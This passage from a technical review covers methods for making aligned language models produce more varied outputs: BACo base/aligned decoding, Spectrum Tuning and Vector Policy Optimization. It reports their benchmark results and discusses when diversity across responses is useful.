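Wang and colleagues get the missing variety from the base model, the model before alignment. Their method, BACo, runs the base and aligned models side by side and uses a simple rule to choose which one supplies each token. In the best version, the aligned model supplies the token whenever its top choice is punctuation or formatting. In all other cases, the choice depends on the probability of the base model's top token. If that probability is below a threshold, many continuations are plausible and the base model supplies the token. If not, the aligned model does. Raising the threshold means that more of the text comes from the base model.

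The tests paired 11 diversity measures with two quality measures, reward and perplexity under the aligned model. In the table, coverage is the area under a method's trade-off curve, averaged over these pairings. Front share is how much of the overall Pareto front the method supplies. Nudging is an earlier method in which the aligned model inserts tokens into the base model's text.

| Method | Coverage, wording | Coverage, meaning | Front share, wording | Front share, meaning |
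|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, varied temperature | 0.098 | 0.098 | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Aligned model, varied temperature | 0.269 | 0.104 | 49.0% | 29.2% |
| Nudging | 0.276 | 0.247 | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| BACo | 0.445 | 0.360 | 24.9% | 40.5% |

BACo covers the widest range of trade-offs between diversity and quality, and the paper reports a 21.3% joint improvement in the two for its best version. When diversity is measured by wording, however, the aligned model still supplies the largest part of the Pareto front. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the long, poor text it produces at high temperatures, which inflates word-based scores.

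The rule for choosing between the two models has only a modest effect on coverage. On one benchmark, choosing at random gave a coverage of 0.409 for meaning, compared with 0.452 for the best rule and 0.397 for the threshold without the punctuation rule. However, the best rule supplied 31.3% of the front, compared with 17.0% for random choice. Mixing two aligned models gave a coverage of only 0.006, so the base model is essential.

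One experiment compared BACo with two truncation methods, min-p and top-p, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. When BACo was tuned to match min-p's average reward, 15% of its responses fell below a similarity of 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p. BACo's share of clearly different responses was nearly twice min-p's, but most of its responses were still alike.

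Four expert annotators also compared BACo with the aligned model. They judged BACo's sets of responses more diverse for 79% of the prompts on one benchmark and 64% on another, though their agreement on diversity was only fair. They also rated BACo's quality higher, at 4.04 against 2.83 and 3.83 against 3.44 on a five-point scale. The two systems had almost the same average reward, so equal rewards need not mean equal quality.

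BACo needs both the base and aligned models in memory, and the base model's weights must be available, which rules out most commercial systems. At high thresholds it tends to stop generating too early. The base model also lacks safety training, so Wang and colleagues recommend content filters.

### Training for a range of answers

Spectrum Tuning starts from the pretrained model and replaces the usual instruction tuning. Sorensen and colleagues gathered more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, such as individuals' survey answers, poems in a given form and draws from a probability distribution. Each training example contains a task description followed by several outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict each output from the description and the earlier outputs. The description doesn't determine which output comes first, so the model predicts it best by giving each valid output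 a probability that matches how often it occurs.

On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the tuned models predicted people's answers with a lower loss than the pretrained models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their accuracy was higher in three, lower in two and about the same in ten, so the gain is mostly in calibration. On free text, they matched the pretrained models in 28 comparisons, beat them in four and lost in one. In the survey predictions, the tuned Gemma typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 26%, compared with 22% before tuning and 2% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. A higher temperature might also raise that 2%, since temperature works well against overconfidence about a single token.

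Vector Policy Optimization, or VPO, trains a model to write several different answers in one output. It suits tasks whose reward has several parts, such as the separate tests that a program must pass. If $r(x,y)$ is the list of partial rewards and $w$ is a random set of weights that add up to 1, a set of answers $S$ earns

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{y \in S} \, w \cdot r(x,y)\Big]$$

Suppose there are two partial rewards, and answer A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.6, 0.6). Training on the plain average would produce C every time, because C averages 0.6 and the others average 0.5. Under VPO, copies of C score 0.60, while A and B together score 0.75. If the user cares about both parts equally, A and B together are worse for them than C alone. With room for three answers, the best set is A, B and C, which scores 0.76 and includes that user's favourite. Bahlous-Boldi and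 colleagues prove that, in general, an optimal set contains a best answer for every weighting if the set is large enough.

They also ran the most direct test of whether temperature can replace such training. They trained one model with GRPO and one with VPO on each of two question-answering tasks, then drew 30 candidates per question at four temperatures. The table shows the average score of the best candidate.

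| Temperature | MuSiQue, GRPO | MuSiQue, VPO | EUREQA, GRPO | EUREQA, VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.251 | 0.285 |
| 1.0 | 0.774 | 0.851 | 0.262 | 0.291 |
| 1.2 | 0.781 | 0.859 | 0.270 | 0.289 |
| 1.5 | 0.788 | 0.865 | 0.273 | 0.287 |

On MuSiQue, raising GRPO's temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 made up about a quarter of VPO's lead at 0.7. On EUREQA it made up about two-thirds, and the gap between the methods shrank from 0.034 to 0.014. On the hard GSM8K problems, the share was a little over half. These results suggest that temperature can recover a useful part of what diversity training provides, but how much varies greatly by task.

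VPO did not help on the one task that used a preference reward model. On UltraFeedback, the best of 50 candidates scored 0.776 with VPO and 0.779 with GRPO, while a single candidate scored 0.700 and 0.741, respectively. The five partial rewards, which included honesty and helpfulness, rose and fell together, so there were hardly any trade-offs for different answers to cover. Even where VPO beats other training, it may fall short of the untrained model. In the maze, its best of 30 scored 0.593, above GRPO's 0.432 but below the untrained model's 0.714.

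### When is variety worth having?

Diversity across responses helps when a system can generate many candidates and reliably pick a good one. Suppose one model solves the same 60% of problems every time, while another has a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt, the first model is better. With five, the second finds at least one correct answer for 92% of problems, but it outscores the first only if a selector picks a correct answer in more than 65% of the cases where one exists. Random selection would leave its score at 40%.

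Programming comes close to the ideal case, because tests can check every candidate. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues looked at 32 hard problems that neither GRPO nor VPO had fully solved in a first round of 30 attempts. In a new round, the best of 30 programs passed 44% of the tests on average with VPO and 26% with GRPO. For letters or stories, a person or a reward model has to choose among the candidates, and a reward model's mistakes do more harm as the number of candidates grows.

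When someone wants one correct answer, extra variety usually lowers accuracy. On MuSiQue, a single attempt scored 0.735 with GRPO and 0.663 with VPO, and raising the temperature barely changed either score. An ordinary aligned model at a low temperature is the better choice for such tasks.

Requests with many equally good answers are different, even if each person wants only one. If a model always names the doctor Amelia, a reader who asks for a single story loses nothing, but a magazine that receives a thousand such stories does. The public also loses if it hears only the majority's view on a contested question. These cases have no selector, so a good method would spread probability over the good answers without making the typical answer worse.
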